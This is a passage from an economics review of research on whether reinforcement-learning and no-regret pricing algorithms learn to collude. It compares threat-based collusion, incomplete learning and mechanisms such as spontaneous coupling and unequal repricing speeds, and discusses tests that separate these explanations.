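One such meeting is rarely enough, because the estimate for the high price has to overtake the estimate for the low price in the "both high" row of each table. The gap narrows if both sellers charge high again, which at first takes another double coincidence, or if both charge low and the estimate for the low price drops. But if only one seller charges high, it earns 0.1180 and may lower its estimate for the high price, while its rival earns 0.3679 and may raise its estimate for the low price. Both tables must also change at about the same time. A seller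 that learns to prefer the high price too early keeps being undercut, and may go back to the low price before its rival has changed. Success becomes less likely with each period that passes, because the sellers experiment less often.

### Where the runs end

Many pairs complete this sequence between period 12,308 and about period 40,000. About 41 percent of pairs end with both sellers playing win-stay-lose-shift, 3.6 percent with both playing always defect, and 2.4 percent with both playing grim trigger. The remaining pairs, about 53 percent, are not in equilibrium.

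Yet by the end, both sellers charge the high price about 75 percent of the time. The two collusive equilibria can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points. The remaining 32 or more come from pairs in which at least one seller could do better with a different rule. This is good evidence that much of the high pricing in this experiment does not come from a collusive equilibrium.

Some of the remaining high prices may not be mistakes, because the test requires a best reply in every situation, including those that never arise once the sellers have settled. Two sellers that play tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last price, fail the test because they respond badly after a cut. But while both charge high prices, neither can gain by cutting, since the rival would copy the cut. Such a pair would count among the 53 percent even though a real threat keeps its prices high. Calvano and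 colleagues used a looser test that covers only the situations the sellers visit. Den Boer and colleagues object that a forced-deviation test cannot settle the question, because pairs outside equilibrium can produce the same dip and recovery in prices.

They also varied how quickly exploration fades, with 1,000 runs at each speed:

| Speed of decline β | Period when win-stay-lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Share of runs ending in either collusive equilibrium |
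|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 123,086 | 54% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 12,309 | 46% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,231 | 16% |
| 10⁻² | 123 | 1% |

Programs that stop exploring early almost never learn to collude in this sense. The share of pairs that reach a collusive equilibrium rises with longer exploration and levels off at about 55 percent. This counts against the view that programs collude only because they have not explored enough. The table does support the narrower claim that learning stays incomplete, because about 45 percent of pairs do not reach a collusive equilibrium even after the longest exploration.

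Other changes to the settings did not produce collusion more reliably. When ε started at 0.292, so that collusion was possible from the outset, the share of win-stay-lose-shift fell to about 36 percent. Den Boer and colleagues also made the sellers more patient by raising δ, which in theory should make collusion easier to sustain, but the share of collusive equilibria fell towards zero as δ approached 1. They suggest that the correct table entries become so large at high δ that the programs stop exploring before their estimates can reach them. In the fifteen-price market, Δ also declined, but it stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. These results come from two different price menus, but they suggest that profits can remain high where programs have trouble learning to collude.

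### Exploration as the culprit

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suspected something similar in a more complicated market. In their experiment, a few firms use Q-learning to decide when to buy electricity, store it in batteries and sell it. The programs are told only to maximise profit, and they learn only from past market prices and their own payoffs. They soon reach outcomes that look collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could be responsible, and that the programs need not be especially sophisticated to produce such outcomes.

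*Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early summary of Abada and Lambin's work, describes a market in which each firm manages batteries for many households. Adding a player that tried to maximise social surplus or reduce excess profits had little effect. Prices became more competitive when a regulated participant traded while the programs were still learning, and also when each small generator had its own program. The success of early intervention fits the idea that programs keep using whatever they happen to learn first. But early intervention might also steer programs away from a collusive equilibrium, so its success does not show whether incomplete learning or collusion caused the high prices.

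Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, tested exploration more directly. They start with two programs without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. If the programs never stop exploring and do so at a constant rate, they do not learn to cooperate. If exploration fades too quickly, they may never learn to compete. At some point both programs estimate a higher value for cooperation than for competition. With little exploration left to correct that estimate, they keep cooperating, which reinforces it.

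The researchers then simulated firms that choose output and remember one period. They trained Q-learners whose exploration rate fell to 0.1, 1 or 10 percent and matched them against one another. More exploration led to less cooperation. This does not, by itself, show whether cooperation was a mistake or rested on punishment, because experiments can correct a mistake and random moves can also disturb rewards and threats. In the two-price market, win-stay-lose-shift can in theory survive exploration of up to 29 percent, yet den Boer and colleagues found that holding the exploration rate at 10 percent could still lower collusion substantially.

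Abada and colleagues also report that the apparent collusion disappeared when they replaced Q-learning with more sophisticated algorithms, including actor-critic networks, which learn a pricing rule and an estimate of its value at the same time. But Frick's actor-critic programs learned to reward and punish in the logit market, so more sophisticated algorithms do not always price competitively.

### How large is 41 percent?

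Supporters of the collusion view can reply that 41 percent is a lot for programs that nobody told to cooperate. If both sellers drew their rules at random, they would both pick win-stay-lose-shift only once in 256 times. Only 3.6 percent of pairs reached the competitive equilibrium. Of the runs that reached any equilibrium, meaning that both programs had learned to reply well to each other, about 92 percent reached a collusive one.

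Den Boer and colleagues deny that this amounts to learning collusion "systematically", which they take to mean with probability one. That is a strict standard, and buyers would still have reason to worry about a 41 percent chance of a self-enforcing monopoly price. In the 2026 published version of the paper, den Boer and colleagues state that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that do not matter to the firm, and with a degree of synchronisation between competitors that suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

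Q-learners are not unusually good at cooperating when compared with people, who are a better benchmark than random choice. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with human players in the same repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50, and the cooperator earned 12. If both defected, each earned 25. The reward for joint cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, which made twelve versions of the game. With the usual settings, under which random exploration reaches each table entry about 20 times, humans cooperated more than Q-learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Q-learners never cooperated more than 60 percent of the time, while human cooperation reached 90 percent.

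Kasberger and colleagues also trained programs that explored each entry about 1,000 times. This did not reduce cooperation everywhere, as it should have if cooperation came only from too little exploration. At δ = 0.95, cooperation fell by about 30 percentage points when the reward was 32, and 92 percent of programs learned always to defect. When the reward was 40 or 48, cooperation rose by about 30 points, and the programs cooperated slightly more than humans did. On the same scale, the two-price logit market's reward for cooperation is about 45, although a seller whose rival undercuts it earns only about 7, compared with 12 in the games. The market therefore looks most like the games in which thorough exploration increased cooperation, which agrees with the rise from 46 to 55 percent that den Boer and colleagues found.

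The rules behind these averages also changed with exploration. With less exploration, many programs learned to cooperate only after both had defected. Two such programs alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. Either one could earn 50 instead of 48 or less by defecting in the cooperative round, and both would still defect in the next round. In the games with high rewards and patient players, this rule became less common once exploration was thorough enough. Win-stay-lose-shift became more common as exploration increased, and it was the most common rule once random exploration reached each entry at least 100 times.

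## The case that high prices need neither threats nor mistakes

Several economists and computer scientists have built models in which prices are high even though no threat of punishment protects them and no seller is overlooking a profitable price cut. The high prices come from how the programs work or from which programs compete with each other. The two earlier explanations instead assume that, without such a threat, some seller must be missing a profitable cut that a better program would find.

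Prices can rise even when each seller is doing as well as it can given the other's program. This can happen when one seller commits to a learning rule and its rival then adapts to it, or when one seller reprices faster than the other. Prices can also rise when two sellers' price tests happen to coincide, or when their estimates rise and fall together. These sellers miss profitable price cuts because of how their programs gather data, and running the programs longer may not fix this.

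### One seller learns and the other adapts to it

A firm that installs a pricing program commits to it for at least a while, and a rival that enters later can treat it as fixed. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) models this with two sellers of identical products that cost nothing to make. Prices run from 1/k to 1 in steps of 1/k. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, sellers with equal prices split it, and buyers will pay up to 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1, while competitive prices are at most 2/k, or 0.02 with a hundred possible prices.

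The first seller, called the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the extra profit the seller would have earned by always charging the best single price, given the prices its rival charged. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per period shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rival does. The second seller, called the optimiser, may use any program.

The theorem's one condition is that the optimiser earns at least as much against the learner as it would by picking a price uniformly at random from the menu each period. In the long run, both sellers then earn at least a constant fraction of the monopoly profit per period, and buyers pay on average at least a constant fraction of the monopoly price. These fractions do not depend on k, so they stay the same even as a finer menu pushes the competitive price towards zero.

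For example, the optimiser can draw its price uniformly at random from a very fine menu between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p then wins the market with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it settles on 0.50 and earns 0.25. The optimiser wins whenever it draws a price below 0.50, and it earns 0.125 on average. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, even though the optimiser ignores what the learner does.

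The optimiser can do better by choosing the odds carefully. For menus of up to 200 prices, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best fixed set of odds and found that each seller earns about 1/e, or 0.37, so buyers pay about 0.74. A calculation with very small price steps gives the same figure. Suppose the optimiser's price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns 0.37 at any price in that range, because a higher price wins proportionally fewer sales. A slight tilt in the odds makes the learner settle near 1. The optimiser undercuts it in about 63 percent of periods and also earns 0.37.

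Neither seller gains by switching to another program if the learner's algorithm meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. Under this standard, the learner could not have gained by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, such as charging 0.90 whenever it charged 0.95. Against a rival that always chooses its prices with the same odds, no program can earn more than the best fixed price would, and the learner is already guaranteed almost all of that profit.

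The optimiser cannot gain for long by undercutting the learner. If the learner stayed near 1, the optimiser could charge slightly less in every period and earn almost 1 instead of 0.37. But still lower prices would then earn the learner more, and it would follow the optimiser down. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues rely here on an earlier theorem by Deng and colleagues, which shows that no strategy against a no-swap-regret learner beats the best fixed odds by more than a vanishing amount per period. The two programs are therefore in approximate equilibrium.

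The learner's pursuit of a rival's price resembles a threat in that it makes a lasting price cut unprofitable. But the learner lowers its price only because a lower price would have earned more. It would do so against any rival at any price level, and its program has no rule for defending a high price.

The result depends heavily on which algorithms the two sellers use. Hartline and colleagues, and Chassang and Ortner, had already shown that prices converge to the competitive level when both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for two "mean-based" no-regret algorithms, which rarely choose a price with a clearly worse average record. However, with twenty prices, their proof guarantees convergence only after more than 10⁷⁸ periods. They also classify online gradient descent, a common learning method, as mean-based, but *The Computable but Not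 Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) contradicts this.

The main theorem also guarantees only small fractions of the monopoly profit. For an optimiser that prices at random, it guarantees about 1 percent, and the figure of 0.74 comes from computation rather than from the proof. Total demand is fixed, so a seller that raises its price loses customers only to its rival. The results extend to a version of the logit market, but only if buyers respond strongly to price differences, and buyers in that version still cannot choose to buy nothing.

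### Price tests that coincide

*Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies sellers that do not observe each other's prices. Each runs price tests as if it were the only seller and treats any effect of its rival's price as random noise. Because a seller cannot detect its rival's price cuts, it cannot punish them.

Both sellers use an algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In period t, it gives each price a score:

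score = average profit at that price so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The second term is larger for prices the seller has rarely tried. The seller always charges the price with the highest score and chooses at random only to break ties. A true monopolist using this method is certain to find the best price eventually.

In the two-price logit market from earlier, two sellers can fail to learn that undercutting is more profitable. Each tries both prices once in the first two periods. Suppose both try the high price first. Each then records a profit of 0.3375 for the high price and 0.2229 for the low one, and neither observes the 0.3679 it could earn by undercutting. If profits contain no random variation, the two sellers now have identical records and apply the same formula, so they charge the same price in every later period.

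Starting at different prices makes no lasting difference. If one seller tries the high price while the other tries the low one, and they then swap, each records 0.1180 for high and 0.3679 for low. Their records are again identical, so their prices match from the third period on. Once each seller has tried both prices four times, the averages are 0.283 for high and 0.259 for low. Hansen, Misra and Pai prove that in such a market the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero.

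Hansen, Misra and Pai's main simulations use a market in which a seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price. Costs are zero, the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. If a seller raises its price by 0.10 while its rival's price stays the same, it loses 0.09 in sales. If the rival raises its price by the same amount at the same time, the seller loses only 0.03. A seller that fits a straight line to its own prices and sales from tests where both prices move together will therefore estimate that customers are a third as sensitive to its price as they really are. Its best price then appears to be 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.80, the monopoly price. The researchers show in an appendix that the same faulty model leads to a price of 0.40 when the sellers' tests are uncorrelated.

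Noise in the profit data determines which case applies, because it makes the two sellers' records differ. Hansen, Misra and Pai ran 500 simulated markets at each of seven noise levels, with 91 prices and two million periods. In the noisiest markets, the median price was 0.47, and the sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3 percent of markets. In the least noisy markets, the median price was 0.75, and the prices were that close in 69 percent. When both sellers instead tested prices at random 1 percent of the time, the median was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

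These sellers are making a mistake. In the clearest markets, each gives up 19 percent of what it could earn against its rival's actual prices, compared with an average of 0.2 percent for the programs of Calvano and colleagues. More time does not correct the mistake. The basic UCB in the proof never stops testing either price, yet sellers that use it still end up charging the high price almost all the time. The simulated sellers use a refined version that permanently drops a price once its record is clearly worse than another's, and their results were much the same after ten million periods. The sellers may also not rush to correct the mistake, since both earn more than they would under competition, although either would gain by being the only one to correct it.

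It is unclear how much noise would separate the sellers' tests. When Hansen, Misra and Pai let the noise grow over time, the median price in the clearest markets was only 0.53. Their proof covers two sellers that use the same algorithm and choose between two prices at the same time, with no noise.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse Q-learners that have no memory and test prices at random, independently of each other. The learners' estimates can still become linked, because each learner updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. They call this "spontaneous coupling".

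In one of their examples, two sellers with no costs choose between prices of 0.50 and 2. Buyers want 3 units minus the lower price, and the cheaper seller serves them all. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. A seller that undercuts earns 1.25 and leaves its rival with nothing. If the sellers start at the high price, coupling works as follows:

- Occasional tests of 0.50 earn 1.25, so the estimate for 0.50 climbs until one seller switches to it.
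- The rival now sells nothing at 2 and soon switches too.
- Both earn 0.625. They charge 0.50 almost all the time, so their estimates for it fall quickly.
- They rarely test 2, so their estimates for it hardly move. Before long 2 looks better to both, and they return to it at nearly the same time.

Neither seller spends long enough at 2 against a low-priced rival to learn how little that earns. The cycle then starts again.

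Banchio and Mantegazza work out how much exploration would end such cycles in a similar game. Two players each have 2 dollars, which they can keep or pay into a pool that grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and is then split equally. Keeping the money always pays more, but both players gain if both pay in. If they start with identical estimates, coupling cannot last once the exploration rate ε reaches

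1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The threshold for ε is 18 percent when g is 1.2 and 67 percent when g is 1.8. Researchers usually set ε at 10 percent or less. Below the threshold, some starting estimates lead both players to keep their money, and others lead to a mixture in which they cooperate at least half the time.

The learning rate probably explains why this result differs from Waltman and Kaymak's proof that learners without memory end up at low prices if they keep exploring at random, but very rarely. Waltman and Kaymak set the rate to 1, so a single test could overturn an estimate, while Banchio and Mantegazza study the limit in which each update is tiny. In Waltman and Kaymak's simulations, high prices also became more common as the learning rate fell.

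The same mechanism can lead learners to divide a market. In simulated auctions for advertising keywords, two advertisers would each do best to bid on every keyword, whatever the other did. In 18 of 50 runs, each learned not to bid on the other's brand name, which doubled their expected profit. This coupling disappears if the learners update all their options equally fast, for example by calculating what the untried ones would have earned.

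The proof for the pool game requires the learners to start with identical estimates. When the estimates differ, the learners' paths are chaotic, and Banchio and Mantegazza use simulations instead. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) also uses simulations to extend the analysis to players with different exploration rates. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Banchio and Mantegazza's smooth, deterministic replacement for the random learning process cannot explain the recurring random swings that appear in simulations.

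### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models two sellers that know demand and each choose their best price, without any learning. The sellers differ only in how often they can change their prices, a difference also found among large online retailers.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales equal 1 − its own price + its rival's price. If they set prices at the same moment, each charges 1 and earns 1. Now suppose one seller can change its price during the week and the other only at the start. The fast seller always charges its best reply, a price halfway between the slow seller's price and 1. The slow seller knows that if it raises its price, the fast seller will raise its own by half as much, so the slow seller will lose fewer customers than if the fast seller's price stayed the same.

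| When the fast seller can respond | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (equal speeds) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Before half of the week's sales | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Almost at once | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.56 |

Both sellers earn more than they would at equal speeds, and the fast seller gains more. If the fast seller kept its price at 1.25, the slow seller could raise its profit from 1.125 to 1.27 by cutting its price from 1.50 to 1.125. But the fast seller would respond by cutting its own price to about 1.06, and the slow seller would earn only 1.05.

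Brown and MacKay show more generally that unequal speeds raise both prices whenever the products are substitutes and each seller's best reply to a higher price is to raise its own. Sellers also have a reason to keep their speeds unequal. In the middle case of the table, a seller in a market where both are slow would give up as much as 21 percent of its profit to become fast. If both were fast, either would give up as much as 8 percent to become slow again, so the slow seller has no reason to catch up, even though its rival earns more.

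Prices can go even higher if both sellers commit to fast, automated rules. Suppose each charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both then charge 1.50, the monopoly price in this market, and earn 1.50. A seller that cuts its price to 1.20 earns only 1.44, because its rival's rule lowers the rival's price to 1.40. The rules are smooth and ignore past prices, and a regulator who did not know demand in detail could easily mistake them for ordinary competition.

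This last result is a much weaker prediction than the one about speed, because rules of this kind can support almost any pair of prices, including prices below the competitive level. Brown and MacKay expect high prices because sellers normally follow each other's prices up and down, and because their simulations of a simple trial-and-error process usually ended in high prices. The speed result still requires the slow seller to understand how its rival will respond, and it disappears if both sellers can reprice equally often.

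### Whether to call it collusion

Harrington, like Calvano and colleagues, defines collusion by the sellers' strategy. One advantage of this definition is that a firm can obey a rule based on it. The firm can refuse to install a program that punishes rivals, but it may have no way of knowing the competitive price. The definition also excludes cases such as Harrington's example of a government price floor.

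In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues and in Brown and MacKay, sellers charge high prices without threats and have no reason to change programs. This seriously weakens one argument for defining collusion by threats, which is that high prices without punishment must rest on a failure to optimise and so should not last. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without explicit threats.

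Buyers pay the same high price whatever strategy lies behind it, which is the case for judging collusion by its effect on them. Banchio and Mantegazza call coupling "a form of collusion" because its outcomes look just like those of sellers who punish each other in a market they cannot observe perfectly. Later in the same paper, however, they describe coupling as a mechanism that can support collusive conduct but is not collusive in itself.

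If collusion is defined by its effect on prices, it is hard to identify who did wrong. In Brown and MacKay's example, the fast seller charges less than its rival and sets its most profitable price given the price its rival has posted. In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown point out that such an algorithm can look competitive while raising every firm's prices. It would be odd to accuse either seller of collusion, since the fast one charges less and the slow one only reprices once a week.

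Their example is also a problem for the definition by strategy. The fast seller responds to a price cut by lowering its own price because that earns it the most at that moment, not to punish anyone. But the response also makes the cut unprofitable, which is the pattern a forced-deviation test is designed to detect. To identify punishment, an investigator would have to show that the response goes beyond an ordinary best reply.

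It seems better to reserve the word "collusion" for strategies that rely on threats, and to treat high prices without such strategies as a separate harm. MacKay and a co-author take this position in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), arguing that pricing algorithms can hurt consumers even without collusion. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Brown and MacKay suggest barring algorithms from using rivals' prices, or limiting how often firms may reprice. Neither measure would help against the sellers that Hansen, Misra and Pai describe, who already ignore each other's prices and reprice equally often. In the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, an audit for regret would clear the learner but flag the optimiser, which earns 0.37 per period when a fixed price just below the learner's would have earned almost 1.

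The choice of word may matter less under current US law, because no seller in these four models makes the kind of secret deal that the law has traditionally banned, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains.

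## Whether punishment keeps the prices high

If "collusion" means only strategies that rely on threats, then identifying it requires evidence that a threat keeps prices high. Neither a high price nor a price war after one seller's cut is enough, since a seller may respond with a lower price simply because it earns more at that moment. Another test is to remove what the threat depends on and see whether the price falls.

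### Taking away memory and patience

A program without memory cannot respond to a rival's price cut, and the prospect of a response cannot deter a program that gives no weight to future profit. Calvano and colleagues tested both kinds. Their programs without memory earned only slightly more than the price menu alone produces.

The competitive price of 1.4729 falls between two prices on the menu, 1.466 and 1.505. If both sellers charge 1.505, each earns 0.23628, which is a Δ of about 12 percent. A seller that moved down one step to 1.466 would earn slightly less, 0.23622. So 1.505 is a competitive outcome on this menu, and sellers could reach it without any threat or mistake. They can also settle on 1.466, where Δ is about −2 percent. A reported Δ of 12 percent may therefore reflect only the rounding of the competitive price up to the next price on the menu.

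Reducing patience had a similar effect. As Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ, the average Δ fell smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35, only four points above the rounding figure. The decline began well before δ reached 0.40, the point below which a grim trigger can no longer support the monopoly price. Above that point, full collusion is possible in theory but not guaranteed, and a weaker threat may be harder to learn.

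Δ rose slightly as δ fell below 0.35, although less patient sellers should compete harder. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because δ also changes how fast the programs learn. The weight of new information is roughly α(1 − δ). With α = 0.15, the weight is 0.0075 at δ = 0.95, about 0.10 at δ = 0.35 and 0.15 at δ = 0. Fast updating can disrupt learning while the rival is still making many random choices.

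The patience test is hard to interpret because lowering the discount factor δ both weakens the threat of punishment and changes how the programs learn. Xu and Zhao's programs without memory could not punish anyone, yet they also reached the competitive outcome only at lower discount factors. If prices fall when δ is lowered, either the weaker threat or the change in learning could therefore explain it.

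The memory test is better evidence, though it has a similar flaw. Removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, so the average entry receives 225 times as much experience. The programs might compete because their problem has become easier. But if difficulty alone kept prices up, programs with memory should set lower prices after longer exploration. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, Δ instead tended to be highest where exploration was extensive and updating was slow.

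### A price war that proves less than it seems to

Den Boer and colleagues object to the forced-deviation test using an example from the two-price market. In the example, prices fall and recover even though the sellers' rules are not a collusive equilibrium. Both sellers charge the low price after a period in which only seller 1 charged it, and the high price after any other period.

Suppose researchers force seller 1 to cut its price:

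1. Before the cut, both sellers charge high and each earns 0.3375.
2. Seller 1 charges low while seller 2 still charges high. Seller 1 earns 0.3679.
3. Both sellers now charge low, and seller 1 earns 0.2229.
4. Both have just charged low, so both return to the high price.

The cut leaves seller 1 worse off at any δ above 0.2653, as it does under the one-period punishment rule. The prices also look the same as they would under that rule.

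The result changes if the researchers force seller 2 to cut its price instead. Seller 1 keeps charging high, and so does seller 2 once it can choose its own price again. Seller 2 gains 0.0304 from the cut and is not punished. It could charge low in every period, because seller 1 would never respond. It would then earn 7.36 in discounted profit instead of 6.75, or 9 percent more, so seller 2's high price is a mistake.

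Seller 1 is right to keep its price high, however, because seller 2 would respond to a cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. The example therefore contains a threat against seller 1 but none against seller 2. It shows only that forcing one seller to cut its price cannot establish that both are deterred, not that the price war has nothing to do with punishment.

The best-reply check by Calvano and colleagues would expose this pair, because it would show seller 2 giving up about 8 percent of its possible payoff, compared with an average of 0.2 percent in their experiment. Lopsided pairs should also show up among the forced price cuts. The two programs start out identical, so the researchers would force the seller that faces no threat to cut its price about half the time, and those cuts would be profitable. Fewer than 5 percent of all forced cuts in the experiment were profitable, so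 lopsided pairs could account for at most about 10 percent of sessions.

Den Boer and colleagues also complain that the published price paths are averages, which could hide many sessions with a different pattern. They ask researchers to define a reward-punishment scheme and count the sessions that contain one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso partly do this. Their counts support den Boer and colleagues on one point, since the rival lowered its price in nearly every pair even though hardly any pair was in exact equilibrium.

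### Threats and learning errors in the same market

Each explanation may apply in different cases. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both in a single simulated market, and which one applied depended largely on the amount of random trading.

Their Q-learners trade a financial asset instead of setting a price. Each period has a new asset, which lasts only that period and pays a random amount, 1 on average. Two speculators know the amount in advance and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders, and another group of investors ignores news and buys more as the price falls below the asset's average value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and the noise traders, but not who placed them.

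When the asset is worth more than average, the speculators buy, which pushes the price up and reduces what they earn on each unit. They would earn more if both bought less. In the main setting, a cartel's members would each trade a quarter less than competing speculators and earn about 12.5 percent more. Δ again measures the share of that extra profit the programs obtain.

A speculator cannot see the other's orders. It sees the current asset's value and remembers only the last price and the last asset's value. If the last price moved further than the last asset's value would normally explain, the other speculator may have traded too much, or the noise traders may have moved the price. The size of the noise, σᵤ, therefore determines how well a speculator can detect cheating from the price.

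Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions in each experiment and kept the learning settings the same as they varied the noise. Each speculator chose from 15 order sizes, and a session ended only when neither speculator's rule had changed for a million periods. Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. With many news-ignoring investors in the market, the results divided as follows:

| | Low noise | High noise |
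|---|---|---|
| Range of ln σᵤ | 1 or less | 3 or more |
| Noise compared with a speculator's average order | About 2% or less | About 18% or more |
| What keeps trading cautious | Learned price triggers | Shared learning bias |
| Effect of more noise on Δ | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Effect of more patience on Δ | Raises it | Very little |

Between these ranges, some sessions ended with triggers and others with the bias, and Δ was lower than at either extreme. An observer could not identify the cause from the profit gain alone, since Δ is substantial at both extremes.

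At low noise (σᵤ = 0.1), the average Δ was about 0.75, which in this market means profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues tested the trained programs by adding an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. An order equal to 0.25 percent of a speculator's average trade had no effect on later behaviour. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all made both speculators trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and more weakly in the period after that. A price trigger works this way, with no punishment until the price crosses a threshold and then about the same punishment however large the deviation.

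The programs can acquire such a trigger without planning a punishment. Early on, they rate aggressive trading highest because the other speculator is trading at random. When both then trade aggressively, it earns less, and through occasional experiments the programs find that caution earns more after a period of moderate price movements. Both become cautious in that situation, which makes moderate movements recur. After a large movement, they still rate aggressive trading highest, so the apparent punishment is their earlier behaviour, which they never learned to replace in that situation.

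The strongest evidence for the trigger is another memory test, in which Δ fell to zero when Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' memory, even with low noise and many investors who ignored news. Their comparison with theory is not fully independent, because they chose the length, threshold and probability of the theoretical punishment to match features of the simulations, which made some resemblance inevitable.

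High noise makes speculators cautious in a different way, because bad luck with large orders has a more lasting effect on their estimates than good luck. Suppose a speculator places a large buy order and the noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps, the speculator loses money, and its estimate of the profit from large orders drops sharply. It then seldom tries a large order again, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the large order earns an unusually high profit. The speculator repeats it, and ordinary results soon correct the estimate.

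This bias is strongest against large orders because the same price jump costs more on a larger trade. Both speculators therefore trade too cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that a higher learning rate raises the speculators' profits in this regime, as one would expect if overreaction to recent results is the cause. The extra profit comes mainly from the noise traders, whereas under price triggers it comes mainly from the investors who ignore news.

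Low noise alone is not enough for price triggers to support collusion. If few investors ignore news, the market maker focuses on working out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators then must trade cautiously to hide what they know, even when competing, and the price reveals too little about how either one trades. Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers cannot support collusion in such a market at any noise level, and in their simulations only the learning bias appeared.

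The standard pricing market resembles the low-noise case, since sellers see each other's prices exactly and demand does not fluctuate. The trading results therefore make it more plausible that the programs of Calvano and colleagues learned a real threat of punishment. They also suggest that high prices in a noisier market could have a different cause, even if the programs and the profit gain are similar.

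### Checks that separate the explanations

No single test is decisive, but four of them fail in different ways. The table gives what each should find if the only alternatives are a threat that deters both sellers and a mistake by at least one of them:

| Check | A threat deters both sellers | A seller overlooks a profitable cut |
|---|---|---|
| Best replies along the path of play | Neither seller can gain by changing its rule | At least one seller can gain |
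| Responses off the path, after a forced cut | Cuts by either seller lose money | Some cut pays, perhaps only if it lasts |
| Training again without memory | Prices fall close to the competitive level | Prices may stay high |
| Further training with repeated cuts | High prices can survive | Prices tend to fall |

The best-reply check is the most direct test for a mistake. A seller that passes it at a high price must face a rival whose rule makes a price cut unattractive, but the check does not show why the rival responds. Brown and MacKay's fast seller would pass, although it only ever sets its most profitable price. A seller may also fail by missing the best reply by just one step on the price menu, so researchers need to report how much profit the seller gives up. High profit cannot replace the check, because the correlation between Δ and the frequency of equilibrium was only 0.12 across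 the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried.

In the most common case from Calvano and colleagues' experiment, a seller that has cut its price charges about 1.56 in the next period, and its rival charges about 1.54. This response is no harsher than ordinary competition, since a seller maximizing only that period's profit would answer 1.56 with about 1.51. The sign of a threat is that the rival charges 1.78 in normal periods, even though charging 1.60 would bring it a higher immediate profit.

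Researchers need to force a price cut by each seller in turn, as the lopsided example shows. Den Boer and colleagues also call for tests of permanent price cuts and increases, to show whether the response lasts as long as the deviation. Even a response that deters cuts may be less profitable for the punisher than not punishing. A program whose rule no longer changes will punish anyway. Credibility matters again once the program resumes learning, because it may then learn that punishing lowers its profit, and stop.

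Researchers can test whether high prices depend on information about the past by removing the pricing programs' memory. If prices then collapse, memory was necessary, but it may have helped the sellers coordinate as well as punish. If prices stay high, as they did with Waltman and Kaymak's programs, threats of punishment are not necessary in that setting, though they could still help keep prices high when the same programs have memory.

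In the usual forced-deviation test, Calvano and colleagues keep both learned rules fixed after the cut, so a program that overlooks a profitable cut has no chance to learn from it. Further training provides that chance, but one cut would seldom be enough. In den Boer and colleagues' example, suppose seller 2 correctly estimates the value of the high price at 6.75 but estimates the value of a cut at only 6.00, when it is really 6.78. With α = 0.15, the first cut raises the estimate only to about 6.12. Seller 2 would need about twenty cuts before it preferred the low price.

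If both programs explore again, however, their random choices weaken any threat between them, as den Boer and colleagues found in the two-price market. Prices that stay high through further training are therefore good evidence against a simple mistake. A fall in prices is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that a seller found its mistake or that exploration destroyed a working threat. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by retraining one seller against a rival whose rule stays fixed. The learner then has a stable problem and a fair chance to find a profitable price cut, but this test cannot show whether the rival would keep punishing if it were learning too.

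## Whether collusion can be learned in time and survive a new rival

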